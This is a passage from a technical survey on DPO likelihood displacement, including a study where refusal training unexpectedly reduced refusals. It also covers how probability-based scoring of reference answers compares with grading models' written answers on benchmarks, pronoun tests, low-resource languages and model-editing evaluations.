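In an invented example, each word has two numbers, the first for how negative it is and the second for how ordinary it is. No is (2, 1) and Never is (3, 0). Subtracting Never from No gives (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1), and one training step adds this difference to h.

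| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The margin of No over Never has grown from 2.8 to 4.8, as intended, but the model now answers "Yes" 86 percent of the time. No and Never are both negative, so subtracting Never from No cancels most of what they share. The difference points away from negative words because Never is the more negative of the two.

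Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's log-probability changes more negatively the larger this sum is:

W_y⁺ · W_y⁻ + Σ P(z | x) W_z · (W_y⁺ − W_y⁻)

where Σ runs over all tokens outside the pair. The first term measures how similar the two answers are. The second is large when tokens that are already probable lie in the direction of the difference. They also prove that if h could not change, the chosen token would never lose probability. Displacement in this setting therefore depends on training moving a vector that all the candidate tokens share.

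For longer answers, the hidden vectors at every position matter. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

If H⁺ is (3, 1), a similar rejected answer with H⁻ = (3, 2) scores 1, and a dissimilar one with H⁻ = (−1, 2) scores −11. A higher score predicts more displacement.

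The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely. It also replaces many coefficients with one, although nearly a third of them were negative in real models, so the score needed an experimental test. The researchers ranked pairs from two public datasets by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, a collection of chat answers, the order of the scores matched the order of displacement perfectly in the models tested. Training on high-scoring groups greatly lowered the probability of their chosen answers, while training on low-scoring groups raised it somewhat. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not usefully predict displacement, so displacement depends on how similar the answers are inside the model.

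Using the same pairs for testing and training can cause a problem. Pairs of near-identical answers suit reference scoring, but if the model also represents the two answers as similar, training on them can make both less probable.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement changes what users would read, using two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every request in a set of unsafe requests, about 370 of which were used for training. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one of the two answers was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

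The only purpose of the DPO training was to make the models refuse, but after one pass they refused less often. In new answers to the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusal rates dropped by similar amounts on prompts held back from training.

For over 70 percent of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Training on these pairs resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", since the model learns to prefer one refusal over another and probability shifts to answers that comply. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal also lowered the refusal rate. The researchers used the largest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began, so a smaller one might have reduced the refusal rate less.

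They then compared ways to prevent the drop. One was to add a supervised term to the loss:

DPO loss − λ log P(y⁺ | x)

The extra term penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability, and the constant λ sets how strongly. The other method was to keep only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after correcting the score for length because longer rejected answers tend to raise it. Both methods prevented the drop, but filtering increased refusals more. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back.

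Five percent of 370 is only about 18 pairs, so a run on 18 randomly chosen pairs would help show how much of the benefit came from less training. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. A separate run used human-labelled pairs, each with one clear refusal and one harmful answer, and it also avoided displacement and the loss of refusals.

Later results fit this explanation. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on 20,000 pairs. Half of the pairs had unsafe requests, always with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Ordinary DPO raised the share of safe answers on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, from 47 to 70 percent for Mistral-7B and by smaller amounts for the other two models. So DPO doesn't generally make models less safe. Razin and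 colleagues don't claim that it does, and they suspect that displacement is often benign in general chat training.

### Keeping the chosen answer too probable

Keeping the chosen answers as probable as possible, an obvious precaution, can also lead to worse written answers. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained a closed model with 7 billion parameters and Cohere's Command R with 35 billion. They tried six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the margin once it reaches a fixed target.

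During training, they measured the average log-probability per token of the chosen answers in held-out pairs. They also had the models answer 433 prompts, and a reward model scored these answers and those of a competitor such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. They converted the difference in scores to a win probability with a sigmoid. An answer that scores one point higher than the competitor's therefore counts as 0.73 of a win, whereas a win rate based on counting wins would treat it as a full win.

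Neither a higher probability for the chosen answers nor a wider margin reliably gave better answers. The best results often came at middling log-probabilities. With DPO and IPO, the runs with the widest margins tended to get worse after about 1,000 steps. A curve fitted the relation between log-probability and win probability better than a straight line, with errors about a quarter smaller for both models. But a curve has an extra parameter and always fits at least as well, so the fact that the best models often had middling log-probabilities is more convincing evidence. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because it had no significant correlation with log-probability.

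Shi and colleagues attribute the result to output diversity. Models that gave the chosen answers less probability used a wider variety of word sequences across prompts, and early in training their win probability rose as well. A model that closely follows the reference wording may do worse on new prompts. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary diversity independently of everything else.

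Too much diversity also did harm, and the paper suggests two warning signs. The first is the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly among them. Suppose only two tokens matter, and the probability of the one from the chosen answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. The entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 as the other token catches up, then falls back to 0.47 as that token takes over. For DPO and IPO, entropy and win probability often began to fall at the same point.

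The second warning sign is that the total probability of those ten tokens falls. With the hinge loss, this total shrank while entropy kept rising, so sampling picked unlikely tokens more often. This can produce text that switches between languages.

Factual questions were an exception, since accuracy on two large sets of trivia questions rose with the log-probability of the chosen answers. The best log-probability for those answers therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about recalling facts or about open-ended writing. *AlphaPO* (2025) similarly argues that a controlled amount of displacement helps but too much does harm.

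Adding the supervised term to DPO doesn't reliably solve the problem. Shi and colleagues found that it had little effect on win probability unless it also changed how probable the chosen answers were, and then it could make those answers too probable.

### What a training plot shows

Suppose an evaluator plots the margin, the log-probability of the chosen answers and the grades of freshly written answers throughout training. The cases look like this:

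| Case | Margin | Log-probability of chosen answers | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign displacement | Rises | Falls | Stay as good or improve |
| Harmful displacement | Rises | Falls | Get worse |
| Chosen answers kept too probable | Often rises | Stays high or rises | Stop improving or get worse |

Benign and harmful displacement look the same until someone grades the answers. Ranking accuracy doesn't distinguish them, because the chosen answer often remains more probable than the rejected one throughout. A falling log-probability is a good reason to grade some answers, but it doesn't show whether they are worse.

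Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, report a training run that looks like harmful displacement. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. The chosen summaries lost probability throughout four passes through the data, and 99.6 percent of those that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model's win rate against the starting model was 51.8 percent after one pass, 45.0 percent after two and 34.7 percent after four. Other effects of overtraining could have contributed to this decline.

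### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Several remedies weaken the part of the loss that makes the rejected answer less probable. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ( reward of y⁺ − f × reward of y⁻ )

If the two answers are similar, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other, so a smaller f limits the drop in the chosen answer's probability. Yang and colleagues prove that, with this method, limiting the drop also means a smaller margin. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, a smaller f made the chosen answers more probable but reduced reward accuracy.

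Tests of generated answers gave mixed results. On MT-Bench, DPO-Shift beat DPO in 7 of 16 settings with Llama 3 8B and in 3 of 16 with Qwen 2 7B. It also won a direct comparison with DPO when f was close to 1. However, the judge was shown the dataset's reference answer and asked how close each reply came to it. This favours a method designed to keep reference answers probable, so the result is weak evidence about what users would prefer.

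Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which adjusts β separately for each answer:

β for this answer = β × P_start(y | x) / P_trained(y | x)

If an answer's probability halves, its β doubles, which counteracts a further fall. Chosen answers still lost probability, but much less than with DPO. After four passes, SquaredPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.0 percent, while DPO's had dropped to 34.7 percent. This shows that SquaredPO prevents damage from long training, but the model hardly improved. After one pass, the two methods scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

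Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce the pressure on a rejected answer only once it is already improbable. Their factor g takes the place of f and depends on s, the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. With their default settings, g is 0.99 when s is 0.2 and 0.08 when s is 0.05. They compared methods on Pythia-410M and also tracked unrelated answers. The changes in log-probability were:

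| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO is an older method that ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets. The two methods with the widest margins took the most probability from everything else. Under DPO, the answers that were already most probable gained 5.85, a concentration known as the squeezing effect. DPO-Shift barely helped here, although Yang and colleagues had found a clear benefit on larger models. The problem also varies a lot in size. With ordinary DPO on the same data, the chosen answers' log-probability fell by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B.

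Most of the evidence for Gate-DPO concerns likelihoods. In the test of generated answers, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged responses to 30 prompts. The versions with a gate won all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0 to 68.7 percent. But with so few prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 18 points, and the 32 results aren't independent because they share the same prompts.

*ACPO* (2026) applies the same idea to models that handle images and text. It shows that the chosen answers' implicit reward declines after about 1,000 steps of DPO, and it keeps that reward steady by putting most of the pressure on the rejected answers. These are again measurements on reference answers.

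Filtering has the disadvantage of throwing data away. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a pair can carry useful information even if it doesn't suit a margin-based loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs but uses them for supervised training, and reports better results on Llama 3 8B than Cal-DPO or DPO with a supervised term.

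Zhao and colleagues tested their remedy more thoroughly on generated answers, although it addresses a different imbalance. They estimated how strongly each answer depends on its prompt, then split their training pairs in half by how much the chosen and rejected answers differed in this dependence. Training on the half with larger differences produced wider reward margins but less safe models. Mistral-7B was less safe by 1.3 points on StrongReject and 4 points on another safety test. Their method, B-DPO, gives less weight to whichever answer depends more on the prompt. A judge rated 92.0 percent of Qwen2-7B's answers to StrongReject requests as safe after B-DPO, compared with 84.0 percent after DPO.

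## The same questions scored both ways

In the training experiments, the models changed along with the scores. A more direct comparison uses one finished model and one set of questions to check whether the probabilities the model gives to the reference answers agree with the scores for the answers it writes.

### Agreement question by question

Lyu and colleagues made this comparison in early 2024 with ten open models and three public tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to US history, TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt a model into false answers, and Belebele tests reading comprehension. For each question they recorded the most probable option letter, the most probable full option, and the option the model chose when it wrote a reply. Agreement is the share of questions on which a probability method and the written reply picked the same option. For four of the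 models, in percent:

| Model | MMLU, letters | MMLU, full options | TruthfulQA, letters | TruthfulQA, full options | Belebele, letters | Belebele, full options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 25.2 | 23.9 | 42.2 | 21.2 | 56.3 | 23.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 64.9 | 38.2 | 25.4 | 70.7 | 56.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 59.1 | 49.5 | 63.2 | 28.2 | 63.3 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 84.5 | 71.6 | 78.1 | 59.5 | 93.4 | 79.6 |

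MMLU questions have four options, so two random guesses would match about 25 percent of the time. LLaMA-1-7B's answers under the two scoring methods match no more often than that. Weak models often guess, which could explain much of the disagreement, so Lyu and colleagues also measured the overlap among correct answers only. With option letters on MMLU, that overlap was 89.8 percent for LLaMA-2-70B-chat but only 47.6 percent for Mistral-7B.

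The choice of method also changed which model looked better on MMLU:

| Model | Letters | Full options | Written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.5 | 59.7 | 52.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 44.6 | 52.3 | 41.7 |

LLaMA-2-13B leads Mistral-7B by 6 points when scored by option letters, but trails it by 11 when scored by written replies. Scoring the full options also puts Mistral-7B ahead, so the reversal comes from using option letters, and this other kind of probability scoring would have avoided it. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that two methods choose the same answers. LLaMA-2-13B's scores from letters and from written replies are 3 points apart, although the two methods chose different options on 41 percent of the questions.

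Lyu and colleagues then compared MMLU scores with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies and pick the better one. Five of their models had Arena ratings. These models' ranking on MMLU questions about world religions, politics or business matched their Arena ranking fairly well, but their ranking on college mathematics, formal logic or college physics matched it poorly.

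This is weak evidence. Five models in random order would reach a rank correlation of 0.9 or more one time in 24, so two or three of the 57 subjects might reach it by luck. The comparison also included scores from written replies, so a poor match may come from the subject matter rather than the use of probabilities.

### When the reply doesn't start with a letter

Option-letter scoring compares the probabilities of the option letters at the first position of the reply, but chat models often start with something else. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with a probability of 0.90, "C" with 0.04 and "A" with 0.02. The evaluator records C, although the model may well go on to answer A. The letters hold only a few percent of the probability at that position, so their order is weak evidence of which answer the reply will give.

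Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this matters. They gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions and 414 survey questions about public issues, and shuffled the options ten times. To read the choice out of each written reply, they trained a classifier on replies they had labelled by hand. On the survey questions, its accuracy was 99 percent. The MMLU results for five of the models, in percent, were:

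| Model | First token and reply differ | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

Where the mismatch was large, scoring the first token made the model look worse than it was. On the survey questions, the mismatch fell from 66.2 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model to 13.3 percent for the largest. Stricter instructions, the strictest of which told the model to start with a letter, reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it.

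Refusals caused a good part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B Chat refused about half of the survey questions and every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios. The option letters still have probabilities when a model refuses, so the evaluator can record a choice that no user would have seen. Someone who wants to know what the model has learned may prefer to use that choice, but a study of the opinions it expresses needs to count the refusal. A considerable mismatch remained even without refusals.

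An example in the prompt could badly distort the first token. When the researchers included a made-up question with "Answer: C" below it, Llama 2 70B Chat's most probable letter was C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly. But when "A/B/C" replaced "C" in the example, both the first tokens and the written answers shifted towards A and B.

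### Which score is steadier?

In *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) reordered the options, added typing errors and swapped words in MMLU questions, then measured the entropy of the answers across repeated runs. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if two answers each come up half the time.

| Model | First token and reply differ (%) | Options reordered: first token / reply | Typing errors: first token / reply |
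|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 0.87 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 1.04 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.40 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 0.96 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.34 |

Written answers were much steadier for the three models with a high mismatch. Mistral 7B usually begins its answer with the option letter, so both methods measure nearly the same thing and are about equally steady.

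Part of the problem was that the evaluation read probabilities at the first token, but Llama 2 always started its replies with a space and Gemma usually started by repeating "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the probability scores slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers. The researchers also tried PriDe, a correction that estimates and removes a model's general preference for certain option letters. Even with this correction, the probabilities for Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B depended more on the position of the right option than the written answers did.

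A model that refuses a question ten times out of ten has an entropy of zero, so this measure counts it as perfectly steady. In the earlier survey experiment, written answers were also steadier for five of the six models, but some of Llama 2 7B's apparent consistency probably came from repeated refusals.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a test of university-level mathematics, argues instead that ranking options by log-likelihood is more reliable, partly because it needs no program to find the answer in a reply and is less sensitive to the order of the options. Ranking does remove the need for such a program, but ranking option letters wasn't less sensitive to order in the models that Wang and colleagues tested. Ranking full answer strings could behave differently.

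A recent study of bias did find that accuracy varied less when scored with probabilities. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) gave models personas, such as a woman, a migrant or a Hispanic person, and tested whether this changed their accuracy on 1,800 MMLU questions. It scored Llama 3.1 8B both ways. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy averaged 0.013 with log-likelihoods and 0.020 with written answers, which is 1.3 and 2 questions out of the 100 in each subject. The differences between personas were also smaller with log-likelihoods.

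These results are consistent with each other if steadiness depends on the format of the reply. Sorokovikova and colleagues told the model to write only a letter. A newer model probably follows that instruction, in which case writing the answer adds little besides some noise. When a model follows the instruction less reliably, the letter probabilities at the start of its reply have little to do with its answer, and they can change for many reasons.

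An evaluator can also get a steady score and still miss what they are looking for. Across four other models, Sorokovikova and colleagues compared 720 pairs of personas on MMLU and found only five significant differences, two of which remained after correcting for the number of tests. They then asked models what starting salary a person should request in a job interview. This time 111 of 400 pairs differed significantly, when about 20 would be expected by chance, and the models often suggested much lower salaries for women than for men. An evaluator who used only MMLU would have found almost no bias with either scoring method.

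### Finding the answer in the reply

The most recent comparison shows the gap is usually small but can be very large. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On one of them, which has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, they scored eight open-weight models both ways. The median gap was 2.8 percentage points. But Gemma-4 31B fell from first place by probability, with 86.6 percent, to seventh on its written answers, with 45.7 percent. Qwen3.6 35B was seventh by probability, with 59.2 percent, and tied for first on its written answers, with 85.9 percent.

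A model's score on written answers depends on the rule used to find the chosen letter in its reply, so Gemma-4's results don't show that it recognises right answers but can't write them. The test's software includes several such rules, which can produce very different scores. On the same stored replies, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3 percent when the whole reply had to match the right letter and 80.0 percent when only the beginning had to match, because it usually gave the letter first and then kept writing.

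The researchers also repaired the prompts, length limits and answer extraction on a smaller test of 100 computer security questions. In percent:

| Model | Probability scoring | Written answers, original set-up | Written answers, repaired set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 66 | 59 | 90 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 80 | 57 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49 | 36 | 86 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82 | 78 | 81 |

With the original set-up, all four models seemed to do worse when scored on their written answers than when scored by probability. After the repair, three of them did better on written answers, and Llama-3.3 did about equally well on both. Much of the original gap therefore came from the software around the models. The repair didn't help every model, though, as another fell from 87 to 76 percent. With only 100 questions, the margin of error can reach 7.5 points.

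The remaining advantage for written answers may come from reasoning, because Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers and can't do so when the options are scored directly. On the larger test, the original software stopped generation at the first line break, which cut Qwen3.6 off inside its reasoning and left an empty answer. Berriche and colleagues fixed this before making the comparison on that test.

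### Hiding the options

All of these tests put the options in the prompt, even when the model wrote its answer. Users normally ask questions without supplying four possible answers, so we have to account separately for the change from scoring probabilities to reading what the model writes and the change from showing the options to leaving them out.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, varied both. They used the hardest questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, because a program can check a free-form answer to these almost perfectly. They then compared other ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B with the program's verdicts, using a measure called Scott's π:

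π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

π is 1 when two methods always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If they agree on 75 percent of questions and would agree on 50 percent by chance, π is 0.5.

| What the model sees | What the evaluator scores | π |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Probability of each option's text | 0.07 |
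| Question and all options | The option the model chooses in writing | 0.26 |
| Question and one option at a time | Whether it judges every option correctly | 0.43 |
| Question only | Free-form answer, graded by DeepSeek V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Question only | Free-form answer, compared with a reference answer by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |

The model also writes its answer in the second row, so that row isolates the effect of showing the options. Agreement with free-form correctness was only 0.26. Choosing between listed answers is easier than producing one, and in 85 percent of the disagreements the model picked the right option but gave a wrong free-form answer.

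In the first row, the options are hidden and the evaluator uses probabilities. Agreement was close to chance, so hiding the options doesn't make probability scoring reliable. Chandak and colleagues suggest this may be because the model has to assign a probability to the answer immediately, without working through the problem. Few people could do competition mathematics that way either. A fairer test of probability scoring alone would let the model write out its reasoning before scoring the options, but their comparison doesn't include one.

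Both changes matter on these questions, but the two figures can't be added together or used to tell which change matters more. The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of scoring by probabilities, at least for option letters, because the options were visible in both conditions and the reply was the same. The mismatch between the letter probabilities and the written reply ranged from 9 to 51 percent on MMLU and depended mostly on how well the model followed the requested format.

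Judging the options one at a time gave an estimated accuracy of about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent from comparing free-form answers with references. But π was only 0.43 because the two methods gave credit for different questions, which the averages alone don't show.

Answer options can help a model even when it never sees the question. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It got 39 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10 percent. A model that sees the question may not use these clues, but its multiple-choice score can't show whether it did.

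The researchers also had people grade 800 free-form answers from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Small language models that compared each answer with a reference agreed with the human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results agreed with the graders much less. Hiding the options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points, and several models changed rank. For example, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B dropped on MMLU-Pro.

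These figures apply to questions that make sense without answer options and have only one right answer. More than half of the original questions did not meet both conditions, and the rest lean towards science and mathematics. Creative writing or advice would need another kind of grading.

*Correct Looks Better*, presented at a 2026 conference, suggests that model rankings on free-form questions don't depend much on who does the grading. It turned five well-known tests into free-form questions and ranked models both by the share of correct answers and by a judge's choices between pairs of answers. The rankings had a correlation above 0.9. When both answers in a pair were right, or both wrong, text that repeated the final answer could sway the judge, but this had little effect on the overall order.

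### Pronoun tests converted in both directions

Exam questions don't show what happens when no options are listed. Subramonian and colleagues studied such a case using three existing tests of misgendering, which is referring to a person with the wrong pronouns or other gendered words. They converted each test into the other format so that they could apply both methods to the same material.

Two of the tests, MISGENDERED and RUFF, consist of sentences with a blank. One example gives Aamari's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs (neopronouns, which are newer alternatives to he, she and they) and then leaves out the pronoun in a sentence about Aamari. The original tests use reference scoring. For the written version, the researchers had the model continue the text either from just before the blank or from the end of the sentence, with the blank filled in correctly.

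The third test, TANGO, already has the model continue a text. To make a version for probability scoring, the researchers cut each continuation so that it contained only one pronoun, then tried all four pronouns in that place. They also had to adjust the verbs, since "she was" becomes "they were".

They ran six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families and generated five 50-token continuations for each text. A program took the first pronoun in each continuation as the model's choice and counted continuations without pronouns as correct. The two methods' results differed in 20.2 percent of cases overall and in 24.2 percent of cases with the pronoun xe.

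A disagreement of 20 percent may sound tolerable, but the correlations were much less reassuring. With the text cut off before the blank, they ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 on MISGENDERED and from −0.06 to 0.24 on RUFF. Arithmetic explains how both can be true. If each method passes 89 percent of the cases and the verdicts have nothing to do with each other, they still disagree on only

2 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 19.6 percent

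because most cases pass both tests anyway. On MISGENDERED, knowing that a model had failed one test gave almost no information about whether it would fail the other.

The correlations on TANGO were far higher, ranging from 0.40 to 0.76. The model itself wrote the sentences around the blank, so the evaluator scored text the model actually produces. People wrote the sentences in the other two tests, and Subramonian and colleagues conclude that the models would be unlikely to produce them on their own. But some of the agreement on TANGO is built in, because both methods use the same continuation.

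Under their formula, given earlier, random sampling sets a minimum level of disagreement. If a model samples "she" with a probability of 0.7 and "they" with 0.3, the two methods yield different pronouns at least 30 percent of the time, even if "she" scores highest in reference scoring. With greedy decoding, this minimum would be zero. The formula also counts two different wrong pronouns as a disagreement, although both tests would show misgendering.

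Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations from MISGENDERED and RUFF and found problems that neither automatic method could catch. Some continuations started with the right pronoun and later switched to a wrong one. In others, the program reported an error because the first pronoun referred to another person, or because "them" referred to things. Models often repeated the name instead of using a pronoun, which the program counted as correct. Llama 70B did this especially often for people who use xe.

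The readers also noted gendered words other than pronouns. After a text saying that Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his, some models still wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl". A test that compares only pronouns can't detect this, whether it uses probabilities or the model's own text. The readers agreed with each other on 96 percent of the pronoun labels in a shared sample, and for many models the program's labels matched theirs less often than that.

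### Languages with little training data

The methods also agree less in languages where a model performs worse. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their comparison in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Swahili with Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, both agreement and accuracy were lower than in English.

Reference scoring may still be the more useful method for a model that can barely write a language. Pant and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and three smaller models on Romanized Nepali. Before fine-tuning, 54 to 92 percent of the smaller models' answers looked like English, depending on the model and prompt. Llama-3.1-8B returned nothing for 141 of 1,000 prompts in the standard format. Its answers also had the lowest overlap with the references, scoring 9.9 out of 100 on a measure that compares short sequences of characters and words. Yet it gave the reference answers the highest probability. After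 fine-tuning, its answers had the highest overlap, at 31.2, narrowly ahead of Qwen2.5-3B at 30.6.

Someone choosing a model to fine-tune would therefore have done better with the reference probabilities than with this measure of the untrained models' writing. The choice of overlap measure also matters. BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, ranked Llama-3.1-8B first even before fine-tuning. The probabilities also greatly exaggerated the benefit of the larger model. In every training run, it gave the reference answers clearly higher probability than Llama-3.2-3B did, but its written answers scored only 0.7 points higher on average, and one of the smaller model's runs scored higher than two of the larger model's three.

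## Models altered by editing, steering or fine-tuning

Researchers often change one thing about a model, such as a fact it states or its willingness to give reckless advice, and then have to check whether the change worked. Reference answers suit this check because the researcher knows in advance which answer should become more probable. But the results sometimes differ greatly from what the altered model writes. Some changes look successful when tested on reference answers but never appear in the answers users see, while others are detectable on reference answers but too small to show in a few hundred written answers.

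### Rewriting a fact

Model editing corrects a model's answer to a factual question without retraining the whole model. For example, an editor might teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. The usual test feeds the model the question and the reference answer, then checks at each position whether the reference token is the model's most probable token. The score is the share of tokens that match. Like reference scoring, this test uses teacher forcing, but it is coarser because it doesn't measure how probable each reference token was.

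Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this test with one closer to ordinary use. They applied six editing methods to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one edit at a time. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions, from three public collections and tested each model on the 10,000 to 13,000 questions it had originally got wrong. In the realistic test, the model read an instruction and the question and wrote until it stopped by itself, and another model judged the answer. Average success on QAEdit was 95.6 percent in the usual test and 38.9 percent in the realistic one. On ZsRE, an older set of questions, the averages were 95.6 and 43.8 percent, so the new questions aren't the main cause of the gap.

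The two tests differ in four ways. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers edited Llama-3-8B on 3,000 of the questions and changed the settings step by step. Of the editing methods in the columns below, FT-M fine-tunes part of the model, ROME and MEMIT rewrite weights where the fact seems to be stored, and GRACE and WISE add a memory module. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and all figures are percentages.

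| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation instead of teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Answer no longer cut to the reference's length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

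When the prompt contained an instruction, replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowered every method's score by 8 to 38 points. This is the compounding error discussed earlier, measured on real edits. The model edited with GRACE generated text that matched almost none of the reference tokens, but it still scored 41 percent under teacher forcing, probably because the rest of a name is easy to guess after its beginning. The effect was smaller without the instruction. FT-M stayed at 100 percent, and only WISE lost more than 4 points.

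For four of the five methods, letting the model decide when to stop lowered scores more than removing teacher forcing did. Edited models often gave the right answer and kept going. One wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over, and another added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". A reader who sees the correct name repeated still learns the fact, so part of the drop reflects a failure to stop rather than a failed edit. But a test that cuts the answer to the length of the reference can't detect the repetition or the false addition.

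The difference remained when the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row. FT-M on Llama-3-8B still scored 92.5 percent in the usual test, but only 22.9 percent in the realistic one. Across all the methods and models, the success rate in the realistic test averaged 9.3 percent.

### Whether unrelated facts survive

A good edit also leaves a model's answers to unrelated questions unchanged. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers test this, starting with an unedited model. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of the questions that ZsRE provides for checking unrelated facts. According to a judge, the model's own answer agreed with the reference on only 33 percent of them. Under teacher forcing, the model's predictions matched 40.6 percent of the reference tokens on those questions and 37.6 percent on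 the rest. The token-match score is meant to show whether a fact has survived an edit, but it hardly depends on whether the model gave that fact before any edit. The researchers attribute this to fluency, since after "Massachusetts" a model predicts "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

They then made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT. Its loss contains a term that protects other knowledge, and they varied the strength of that term by a factor of 10,000. As an alternative to reference answers, they compared the model's next-token probabilities immediately after each question, before and after the edit. One of their measures is the overlap between the k most probable tokens:

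overlap = (number of tokens in both top-k lists) / k

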